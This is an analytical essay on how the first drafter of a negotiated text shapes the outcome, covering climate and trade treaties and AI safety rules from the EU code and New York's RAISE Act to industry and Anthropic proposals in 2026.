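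In the second week of the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the Danish presidency wanted to propose a compromise text because the official texts were long and full of unresolved passages. Several delegations objected to a text from outside the formal talks. On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled most of a short political accord, which a somewhat larger group of countries then discussed. But the full conference worked by consensus, and a few countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and Tuvalu, refused to adopt the accord, so the conference only "took note" of it.

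The leak may not have caused the failure. Governments disagreed about which countries had to cut emissions, whether their commitments would be binding, and who would check them. Even with an open process, the American delegation would have struggled to promise anything that needed the Senate's consent.

But a year later, governments meeting in Cancún adopted much of the same content. They accepted the goal of limiting warming to 2°C and the promise of $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, with only Bolivia objecting. The Mexican hosts had consulted widely and avoided any appearance of a secret text. Governments had also had a year to consider the accord, and many had already endorsed it, so openness doesn't fully explain the change. Still, the theory that a chair's influence depends on looking impartial fits the contrast better than the theory that it depends only on information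 and formal powers.

### Who owned the text before Paris

In February 2015, ahead of the Paris conference, governments met in Geneva and compiled their proposals into a text of about 90 pages. In October the two co-chairs replaced it with a draft of about 20 pages. Developing countries complained that the co-chairs had dropped their positions, and delegates put many of them back. This more than doubled the draft's length, but governments could recognise the text as their own.

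On 5 December the delegates gave the French presidency a draft of 48 pages. The French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, published successive versions and consulted the main groups between them. His officials had assured delegates that France had no secret text. On 12 December he presented a final version for the delegates to accept or refuse as a whole.

Fabius therefore ended up with about as much control over the text as the Danish presidency had wanted. He got that control only after all the parties had seen the earlier versions, and they could still object. The final draft said that developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets. The American delegation wanted "should", because a binding duty might have required the Senate's consent. An official read out the change as a technical correction, and Fabius declared the agreement adopted.

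The delegates in Paris also had an easier task because the agreement let each country choose its own target, so they did not have to divide up emissions cuts. The United States and China had jointly announced their climate plans in November 2014, which removed one of the main obstacles that negotiators had faced at Copenhagen. France's handling of the text probably helped governments accept a compromise that their leaders already wanted to reach.

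### How much text do treaties repeat?

Researchers have tried to find out who wrote a treaty by comparing it with earlier ones. *Who wrote the rules for the Trans-Pacific Partnership?* (Allee and Lugg, 2016) compared that trade agreement, which 12 countries concluded in 2015, with 74 agreements that its members had signed since 1995. A computer program looked for identical passages of more than six words and divided the number of matching words by the length of each earlier agreement.

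| Country | Average share of its earlier agreements' text that reappears |
|---|---|
| United States | 44.7% |
| Australia | 33.1% |
| Peru | 33.0% |
| Canada | 32.7% |
| Japan | 24.6% |
| Mexico | 23.5% |

The ten earlier agreements with the highest shares were all American. US text also had the highest share in 11 of the 15 chapters that Allee and Lugg compared separately. The US share was 79.9% for investment, a priority for American negotiators, but only 18.7% for antidumping rules. Peru's earlier text had the highest share for electronic commerce and government procurement, and Australia's for the environment.

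These figures measure how much of an older treaty's text reappears in the new agreement, so they don't mean that the United States wrote 45% of the agreement. If an old treaty has 10,000 words and 4,500 of them reappear in a new one of 100,000 words, the old treaty's score is 45%, although the shared words make up only 4.5% of the new treaty. Some passages also appear in several countries' agreements, so more than one country gets credit for them.

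Lugg, Lund and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate each country's share of a treaty's text directly in *Determining the Authorship of Preferential Trade Agreements*. They analysed 493 trade agreements with a statistical model that learns which topics each country tends to include and which words go with each topic. For every word in a treaty, the model then estimates which signatory most likely supplied it. The shares for each treaty add up to 100%.

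The model attributes 94% of the agreement between the United States and Colombia to the United States, but only 41% of the North American Free Trade Agreement with Mexico and Canada. India's estimated share was 70% of its agreement with South Korea and 11% of its agreement with Japan. Countries with larger economies than their partners had larger shares on average.

The size of that effect is hard to believe, though its direction is more credible. Lugg and colleagues report that every extra $10 billion in economic size adds half a percentage point to a country's share. At that rate, an advantage of $2 trillion would add 100 percentage points, and the American economy exceeds Colombia's by much more. The model's input also doesn't include drafts, so it may attribute a standard clause to whichever signatory has used it most often, even if the other side proposed it.

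### Separating the pen from the power behind it

Copied text has several possible explanations. A strong state may insist on its usual terms, and would get them even if the other side wrote the draft. A weaker state may be glad to use wording that someone else's lawyers have already checked. Or the drafter may gain because the others can't find the problems in its text or don't have time to write a replacement. Drafting itself gives the drafter an advantage only in the last case.

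*Bureaucratic capacity and preference attainment in international economic negotiations* (Berge and Stiansen, 2022) comes closer to separating these explanations. It studies investment treaties between two countries, which protect each country's investors in the other. Many governments publish a model treaty setting out the terms they would ideally sign. Berge and Stiansen compared 62 of these models with 727 finished treaties, and interviewed 63 negotiators from 34 countries.

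The similarity score is the number of distinct words and short phrases that the model and the treaty share, divided by the number that appear in either. If a model has 1,000 distinct words and phrases, a treaty has 1,200, and they share 800, the score is 800 / 1,400, or 0.57. A perfect match scores 1. The American model of 2004 had the highest average score, although the United States concluded only two investment treaties based on it, with Uruguay and Rwanda.

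Countries with larger economies than their partners got treaties closer to their own model treaties. So did countries with more capable civil services, even after Berge and Stiansen accounted for economic size. Moving from the smallest to the largest advantage in civil service quality raised the expected similarity by about a third of the scale. China and Italy did badly for the size of their economies, while Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden did well.

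The interviews suggest some reasons. Canada puts the lawyers who defend it against investors' claims in the same bureau as its treaty negotiators, so the negotiators know which wordings have caused trouble. In India, separate ministries did these jobs and rarely coordinated. Several negotiators also said that the people with the most legal expertise tend to take over when the two sides need new wording during talks. Part of the advantage of a capable civil service may therefore come from drafting.

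Negotiators told Berge and Stiansen that if only one side brings a model treaty, the talks usually start from it, and if both do, they merge the two. If starting from one's own text were a large advantage, a country should do noticeably worse when its partner also has a model. Berge and Stiansen found no clear difference. Their main estimate was a loss of 0.006 on the scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error of about 0.06 either way. A modest advantage could still exist, particularly since many model treaties resemble one another, but a very large one seems unlikely.

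The evidence on capacity is mixed. Lugg and colleagues found no reliable effect when they measured capacity by the number of trade representatives a country keeps at the World Trade Organization in Geneva. This is a cruder measure, because a large mission may have little to do with a particular trade agreement. Berge and Stiansen's results cover only countries that write model treaties, and these countries tend to be richer and better organised than others.

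The Trans-Pacific Partnership also offers some evidence that power alone did not decide whose wording was used. Japan had the second-largest economy in the group, yet its earlier text scored lower than Peru's. Allee and Lugg suggest that Japan and Mexico may have done badly because they joined the talks late, when much of the text already existed. But Canada joined in the same year as Mexico and did about as well as Australia, which had joined four years earlier. New Zealand was one of the four small countries whose 2005 agreement started the process, but it scored only 25.9%, so being early did not protect its wording once the United States joined.

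In January 2017 the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership before it took effect. The remaining 11 countries suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had wanted, and kept nearly everything else. Wallach (2022), a critic of both versions, described the new agreement as "ever-so-slightly modified". Some members hoped the United States would return, which gave them a reason to leave its text alone. Replacing that text would also have meant reopening bargains among themselves. As a result, much of the American wording survived even though the United States could no longer insist on it.

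## Who drafts AI safety standards among governments, and what do the others change?

In AI negotiations since 2024, the first draft has usually set the structure of the final text. Parties whose signature or approval the drafters needed have then weakened the duties they disliked. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the best-documented example, because its drafters published several versions.

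### Thirteen experts and a European code

The EU's AI Act places broadly worded duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, its developer must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. A code of practice describes how developers can meet these duties. According to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Europe's standards bodies could not have written the details in time, so legislators chose a faster process.

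The European AI Office, which supervises the rules for these models, first planned to draft the code in private. After public and political pressure, it invited outsiders to participate and had 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs write the code. It selected people with no financial interest in the outcome, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Three of the four working groups dealt with safety. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on company governance.

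About 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. More than two thirds were academics and individual experts, and only 4% represented the companies that build the models. But those companies also had their own workshops, where they could say which measures they considered unworkable. CSIS predicted that the most important exchanges would happen in these workshops.

Participants criticised the text and the chairs revised it, much as happened at the law of the sea conference. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, with two weeks for comments. It drew 354 submissions, and the second draft drew another 336.

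In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs said they wanted broad agreement on structure and principles before settling the details. This order protected their structure, because anyone who later objected to a detail was already working within it. Under the draft, each developer would write a framework for managing systemic risks, report on each model before release, and give both documents to the AI Office. Later drafts kept all of these duties but changed others.

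| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts | Independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions |
| Publication | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Summaries, when needed to assess or reduce risks |
| Systemic risks that every developer must assess | Six | Four |
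| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Fixed deadlines, depending on the harm |

The first draft didn't define "sufficient" testing, and it included a question for readers about when testing by outsiders might be counterproductive or unnecessary. Under the final text, a developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one that has already met the standard, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The final text is also more specific about what evaluators should receive, such as access to a model's internal activations and to a version with the fewest safety restrictions. Compared with the first draft, it probably makes testing harder to avoid for a developer with a genuinely new model and easier to avoid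 for one making a modest update.

The rules on publication became weaker. The first draft asked developers to publish their frameworks and reports, but let them remove dangerous or commercially sensitive details. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the final text asks for only high-level summaries, and only when publishing them helps to reduce risks. A model that is "similarly safe or safer" can be exempt. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still calls the summaries a significant improvement, since several companies had published no safety framework.

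The four remaining risks are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The list no longer includes large-scale discrimination or the use of AI to automate AI research, although developers must still look for other systemic risks. Leaving out automated AI research looks more serious now than it did in 2025, given METR's recent work on how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic.

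The drafters also softened a clause on who decides about releases. Under the first draft, developers were to state when outside bodies such as the AI Office would have a say in a release or have to authorise it. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer states whether outsiders have any such influence, and can answer that they don't. The chairs had also planned to add performance indicators for judging developers' compliance, but had dropped the idea by the third draft.

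These comparisons can't show who caused each change. Industry groups complained that the code was too restrictive, while civil society groups thought its drafters deferred too much to companies, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, said he and his colleagues had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. The drafters of the safety chapter mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website. Some of the weaker clauses may therefore reflect the AI Act's limits on what the drafters could ask for, rather than pressure from developers.

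Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories that August.

Meta refused to sign the code but still has to comply with the AI Act, so it gave up a convenient way to show compliance and kept the same duties. A developer can avoid those duties only by staying out of a very large market. The law and the size of that market explain the signatures better than anything the drafters did. The drafters' choices do more to explain why the code consists of frameworks and reports rather than, say, licences or fixed safety thresholds, although the AI Act had already ruled out some alternatives.

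### California's text in New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American state law on the safety of frontier models. New York soon provided a test of whether the first enacted text becomes the base for others. Its legislature had passed the stricter Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it. In December she proposed replacing the bill's entire text with California's, with minimal changes, as Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*.

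The result was a law built on California's text, with a handful of additions that legislators won back, according to City & State (2025).

| Provision | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | California's SB 53 | RAISE after the amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Spent over $100 million on computing for training | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million |
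| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers may not release them | No ban | No ban |
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The change from spending to revenue matters for a start-up that has trained a powerful model but has few customers. It would have had all the duties in the June bill, but does not have the main ones under the final law. Developers must still publish safety plans, but no longer have to do so before releasing a model, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Legislators also got a new state office to monitor AI development.

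Hochul had a procedural advantage because a New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators pass a second one changing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act if she could not replace its text. She signed the original in December and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

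One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between Hochul's proposal and a veto, because California's law already applied to the same companies. The theory of take-it-or-leave-it offers predicts a proposal much like this. Legislators got somewhat more than she had proposed, which suggests that Hochul also preferred a law to a veto and that her offer was less final than it sounded.

The legislators had to give way because Hochul could veto the bill, but she could have used that power to demand many different laws. With days to go before her deadline, California's law was an obvious choice because it was complete and large developers already had to follow it. Lapowsky's anonymous sources said that the lobby group Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's, and that Hochul's proposal ignored those preferences. This is some evidence that the California text was attractive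 partly because it already existed, and not just because it was mild.

National politics also favoured copying SB 53. President Trump was preparing an executive order against differing state AI laws, and some people had suggested SB 53 as a model for a national standard. A political group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was running an advertisement against Alex Bores, the New York bill's sponsor. Hochul's spokesperson denied that campaign donations influenced her decisions.

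California's SB 53 was itself a compromise. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and City & State reports that SB 53 changed significantly at the request of AI developers before it passed. New York legislators therefore started from a text that already contained the concessions developers had won in California, and they had to bargain for every addition. One source complained to Lapowsky that a law meant to set a minimum was becoming a maximum.

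### How the Council of Europe's treaty came to treat companies

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In 2022 it set up a committee to draft the first binding international treaty on AI. The EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, also took part, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

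Early drafts of the international AI treaty covered companies as well as public authorities. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023) reported that by June 2023 the United States was leading an effort to exclude companies. The US proposal would have exempted companies by default but let each country choose to include them, according to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector from potential international AI treaty*. The European Commission opposed this.

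The dispute stalled the talks in January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* noted in the final week of talks that the United States, Canada and Japan had no vote, but the other negotiators wanted their signatures.

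The treaty that ministers adopted on 17 May 2024 applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each country must address the risks, but it can choose between applying the treaty's obligations and taking other "appropriate measures". The American side therefore got only a partial exemption for these companies.

This arrangement, like the menus discussed earlier, can leave companies in different countries with different duties under the same treaty. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the exemptions for most private activity and for national security to limit the treaty's effect.

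The United States' freedom to walk away explains this result much better than drafting does. It faced an early text it disliked, in a committee where it could not vote, and still changed the central provision on companies. It had leverage because EU members were about to adopt the AI Act, so a treaty among Europeans alone would have added fairly little to their law. Much of the treaty's value therefore lay in the signatures of countries with large AI industries.

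The United States signed the treaty in September 2024 under President Biden, but it may never ratify it. The other parties had rewritten the text to satisfy the United States, as happened with the law of the sea.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments discussed an official AI dialogue when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but did not formalise it then. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue existed and that he had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that he did not explain how the system would work.

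Five days later, the White House's summary of the Trump-Xi summit included the incident channel, but it was still unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Within a week, the United States had put a question on the agenda and obtained an agreement in principle, and neither side had to accept the other's definitions.

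The speed may be due more to the subject than to American influence. Poe Zhao, who analyses Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that incident notification was among the most practical starting points, along with uncontrollable AI agents and misuse by non-state groups. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a notification system requires the two countries to recognise shared vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. Earlier direct lines have been unreliable. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

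Chinese officials did not adopt the disputed name "super intelligence", which shows how little a drafter controls when each side publishes its own account. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, did use the new term. An article it published on military decisions calls the technology "SI", which it explains is "commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI".

That article covers the November understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Bessent reported the understanding, but no written statement from the talks included it. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put this in their written summaries. The 2026 understanding seems to cover many more decisions, but officers and diplomats have no agreed text that specifies which ones.

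The two leaders avoided an argument over scope by leaving out a text, but they also left unsolved the problem their understanding was supposed to address. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

Negotiators of a more detailed agreement would have to choose whose rules to use as a template. An American draft might rely on embedded evaluators, as Amodei has proposed. Zhao pointed out that Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, but that Chinese rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a company. Many of those rules apply only when a company offers a service to the public, which may not include publishing a model for others to download. A draft that relies on embedded evaluators would therefore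 require a larger change in China than one based on inspections by each country's own government.

Either government can walk away, and neither can impose its text on the other, so the results so far are limited to what both were willing to do anyway.

### Declarations and those who stayed out

Because most international texts on AI are voluntary, their drafters have to choose between a mild text with many signatures and a more demanding one with fewer.

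| Text or meeting | Who led or hosted it | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | France and India | United States, United Kingdom |
| UN resolution on AI, August 2025 | Spain and Costa Rica | Nobody blocked it |
| UN dialogue, July 2026 | El Salvador and Estonia | Nobody, but the United States took a limited part |
| Paris call, November 2026 | France | United States, China, Google, Meta |

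The 2025 Paris statement dealt with inclusive and sustainable AI and asked for little on safety. About 60 countries and international bodies endorsed it, including China, but Britain and the United States did not. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and included too little on national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation. No single change could have satisfied both governments, since a firmer text would probably have pleased the British and annoyed the Americans. Here too, governments' freedom to stay out explains the outcome more than the drafting does.

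At the United Nations, Spain and Costa Rica led months of talks on a scientific panel and an annual dialogue about AI. The General Assembly, which has 193 member countries, approved both by consensus in August 2025. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* describes the outcome as a minimum common denominator. The text left out military uses, and many developing countries insisted that governments have a say in choosing the panel. The following month, a White House official told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

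The dialogue's agenda in Geneva in July 2026 had separate sessions on the benefits of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first in the consultations beforehand, while most other groups put safety first. A broad agenda was probably necessary to bring so many governments together, but it made safety only one of four subjects. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session. Most governments wanted a forum, and no group of them could make the United States accept rules. These facts explain the modest result better than the choice of Spain and Costa Rica to lead the talks does.

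The American government does write international texts when it can choose the subject. In June 2026, at a summit of its Pax Silica initiative on supply chains for chips and raw materials, it secured the support of 34 other countries for a joint statement on AI that favoured economic growth. New partners could hope for easier trade in AI hardware and a share of American funding. Market power therefore helps explain the support, although a mild pro-growth text was also easy to sign.

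The signatories of the Paris call of November 2026 promised more than those of the 2025 summit statement. According to BetaKit, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when failures could spread. BetaKit counted six governments and ten companies among the first signatories, while the Dutch government listed nine of each. Nobody has explained how these promises would be enforced.

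Google signed the EU's code but not the Paris call, though both provide for independent testing. This fits the idea that a large market with a law behind it influences companies more than a well-written text does. Such a market can't be the only reason to sign, because Google also signed the voluntary White House accord. A company may have political reasons to sign its own government's text and avoid one that its government has refused. Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three, so the American government's refusal did not keep every American company from signing the Paris call.

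### Technical standards that few people contest

Drafting seems to matter more in technical standards bodies, where many parties with a stake in the result do not take part. In March 2025, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted a standard for testing general-purpose models that its backers call the first international standard of its kind. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that a Chinese state-backed academy is leading the effort to build a shared testing system on the standard.

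At its summit in July 2026, the ITU also launched a group on AI in robots, under Chinese leadership, and another on verifying the identity of AI agents. Huawei and China Mobile support the second group, but so do the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments. Arnaud Taddei, a strategist at the American chip company Broadcom who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity, said that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues plan and organise for it.

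Developers of a benchmark can define what counts as a safe model long before any government negotiates a safety threshold. If the only mature test covers harmful answers but not attempts to evade human control, a later treaty that requires "testing to international standards" will have the same gap. The test's developers would have gained this influence without outvoting anyone. American companies could still join the work and propose changes. CSIS describes the results of China's investment in standards bodies as mixed so far.

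## What happens when AI developers write the first draft?

When AI developers write the first draft of a safety standard, they are more willing to accept outside testing than to let an outsider stop a model. In the autumn of 2026, three companies planned a standards body, six signed a one-page accord with the White House, Anthropic circulated a bill in Congress, and OpenAI proposed a common limit on how capable models may become. The main exception to this pattern is a set of principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November, after critics attacked his company's bill as too weak.

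### A standards body still on paper

In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on his idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies tentatively call the planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information.

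The companies' model was FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokers. Their original plan for federal oversight stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. Another reason, according to Stan, is that the draft executive order lacked support inside the administration. The two reasons may be connected, since officials could have been listening to the executives.

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that the proposed body would write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, define what the companies' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice, and support outside organisations that test models before release. Members of the working group disagree about whether the body should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce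 Department, already tests some models, but some members think it lacks the resources to do so thoroughly.

The body would also write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably not be in the first round, but the standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough. Meta would at first avoid a burden that its competitors accept. But if its models later reached the threshold its competitors had chosen, Meta would have to pass tests they had designed around their own models. The companies have not settled who can join, so Meta may still get a say before its models reach that threshold.

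Microsoft is not one of the three sponsors, but it and the sponsors all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that already supports the development of standards. 李 reports that a person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies simply to answer public concern. The new body would differ from the Forum mainly if it could enforce its rules, but nobody has explained what powers it would have.

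Independence could be another difficulty. The working group's possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, one of the organisations that already evaluate Anthropic and OpenAI. If she took the role, she would be advising a body that decides who is qualified to do METR's work. Some of the candidates had not yet been approached in September, so this may never happen.

The companies hoped to open the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A news aggregator has claimed that the body already exists, but neither the companies nor the outlets that reported the plan seem to have confirmed this. In early December it was still best treated as a plan.

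### One page and four layers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary text that Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

| Layer | What the company promises |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use |
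| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently |
| Board committee | Oversee both sets of reports and ensure that the company fixes problems |

The accord lists dangers to monitor, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. But it doesn't define an independent auditor, prescribe any tests, or require anyone to publish the results. If an auditor finds that a new model can break into outside networks, the board committee must make sure the company fixes the problem, but the accord doesn't specify whether the company has to delay the release until then.

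The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so much of the substance is still unwritten. Three of the six companies already have a plan for writing it. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a complete text before the 31 January deadline for minimum internal standards, Meta or xAI may find it easier to adopt most of that text than to write its own in time.

No agency supervises the accord, and there is no fine for breaking it. However, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, notes that the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that breaks a public promise. It also worries that the government could punish companies with little justification, because the text does not define "robust" controls or list the available sanctions. The vague wording may therefore help a company defend itself before a careful court, but also make it easier for an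 administration that dislikes the company to punish it.

The accord suggests that Congress might eventually turn the four layers into law. By contrast, the Dumfries House Principles, which several of the same companies helped write, are not meant to shape regulation, according to The National. They call for developers and those who deploy AI to share a "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but do not specify how to divide it.

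### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been privately circulating its bill in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October. The bill turns a framework that the company released in June into legislative text. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. The research test would cover well-funded start-ups whose revenue falls below California's threshold.

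Developers covered by the bill would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

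According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could then try to block the model, but only under narrow conditions. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model.

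Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading developers had recently disclosed caused harm on this scale. The bill's test is about future harm, so a judge would not have to wait for a disaster, but would have few past cases to help decide whether one was imminent.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) identifies two further obstacles. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

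Some of these clauses probably reflect Anthropic's own experience. In June, the federal government used export controls to make the company suspend two of its models for almost three weeks. A rule that allows only one department to act, and only through a court, would prevent a repeat. The rule serves Anthropic's interests, but a company that feared arbitrary government would also want its competitors to have the same protection.

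The bill would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. According to Hashim, it was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that the bill would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law. If he is right, a legislator who cares mainly about the power to block models should prefer no bill to this one, even though it would create new duties.

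Anthropic's draft bill was one of at least three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had also drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Critics could therefore compare Anthropic's draft with the stricter FRONTIER Act, which would set requirements for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price.

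Bullock also called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Hashim himself preferred its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research to the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic's knowledge of these subjects may have helped it write those provisions, but the clauses on who could stop Anthropic drew most of the criticism.

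Within four days of the leak, Anthropic told legislators that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. This was a quick concession for a drafter, but Anthropic could not make Congress accept or reject the text without changes.

### Five principles, six weeks later

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines a considerably stricter law. He calls it an early outline, so it doesn't contain the definitions that a bill would need. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarises the five principles:

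- Developers would have to assess risks before training and internal use, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or authorised outsiders would test models, with the power to block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would prevent a model from developing its own successor without human involvement.
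- Regulators could block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards were inadequate.

The principles differ most clearly from the October bill in the power to stop a model. The bill would require the government to convince a judge that a disaster was imminent. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the principles would let the government block a model through an administrative process, and stop training as well as release. Suppose a model in training shows signs that it could soon help design a biological weapon, but nobody outside the company can use it yet. A court might not find the danger imminent, but a regulator following the principles could act before training ended.

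In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", which left room for the October bill to replace state rules if it counted as strong. The November position would let states add stricter rules even after Congress passed a strong law. Amodei added that a company that obeys the law should still be open to lawsuits when its carelessness causes harm.

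It isn't clear why the position changed. Criticism of the bill is an obvious explanation, and Anthropic had suggested in October that future proposals would address some of the complaints. Democrats then won control of Congress, and many of them oppose overriding state laws. A drafter that expects a stricter legislature has reason to offer a stricter text, whatever its own preference. But Trump still opposes broad restrictions on AI, so a law based on the principles would also have to get past his veto.

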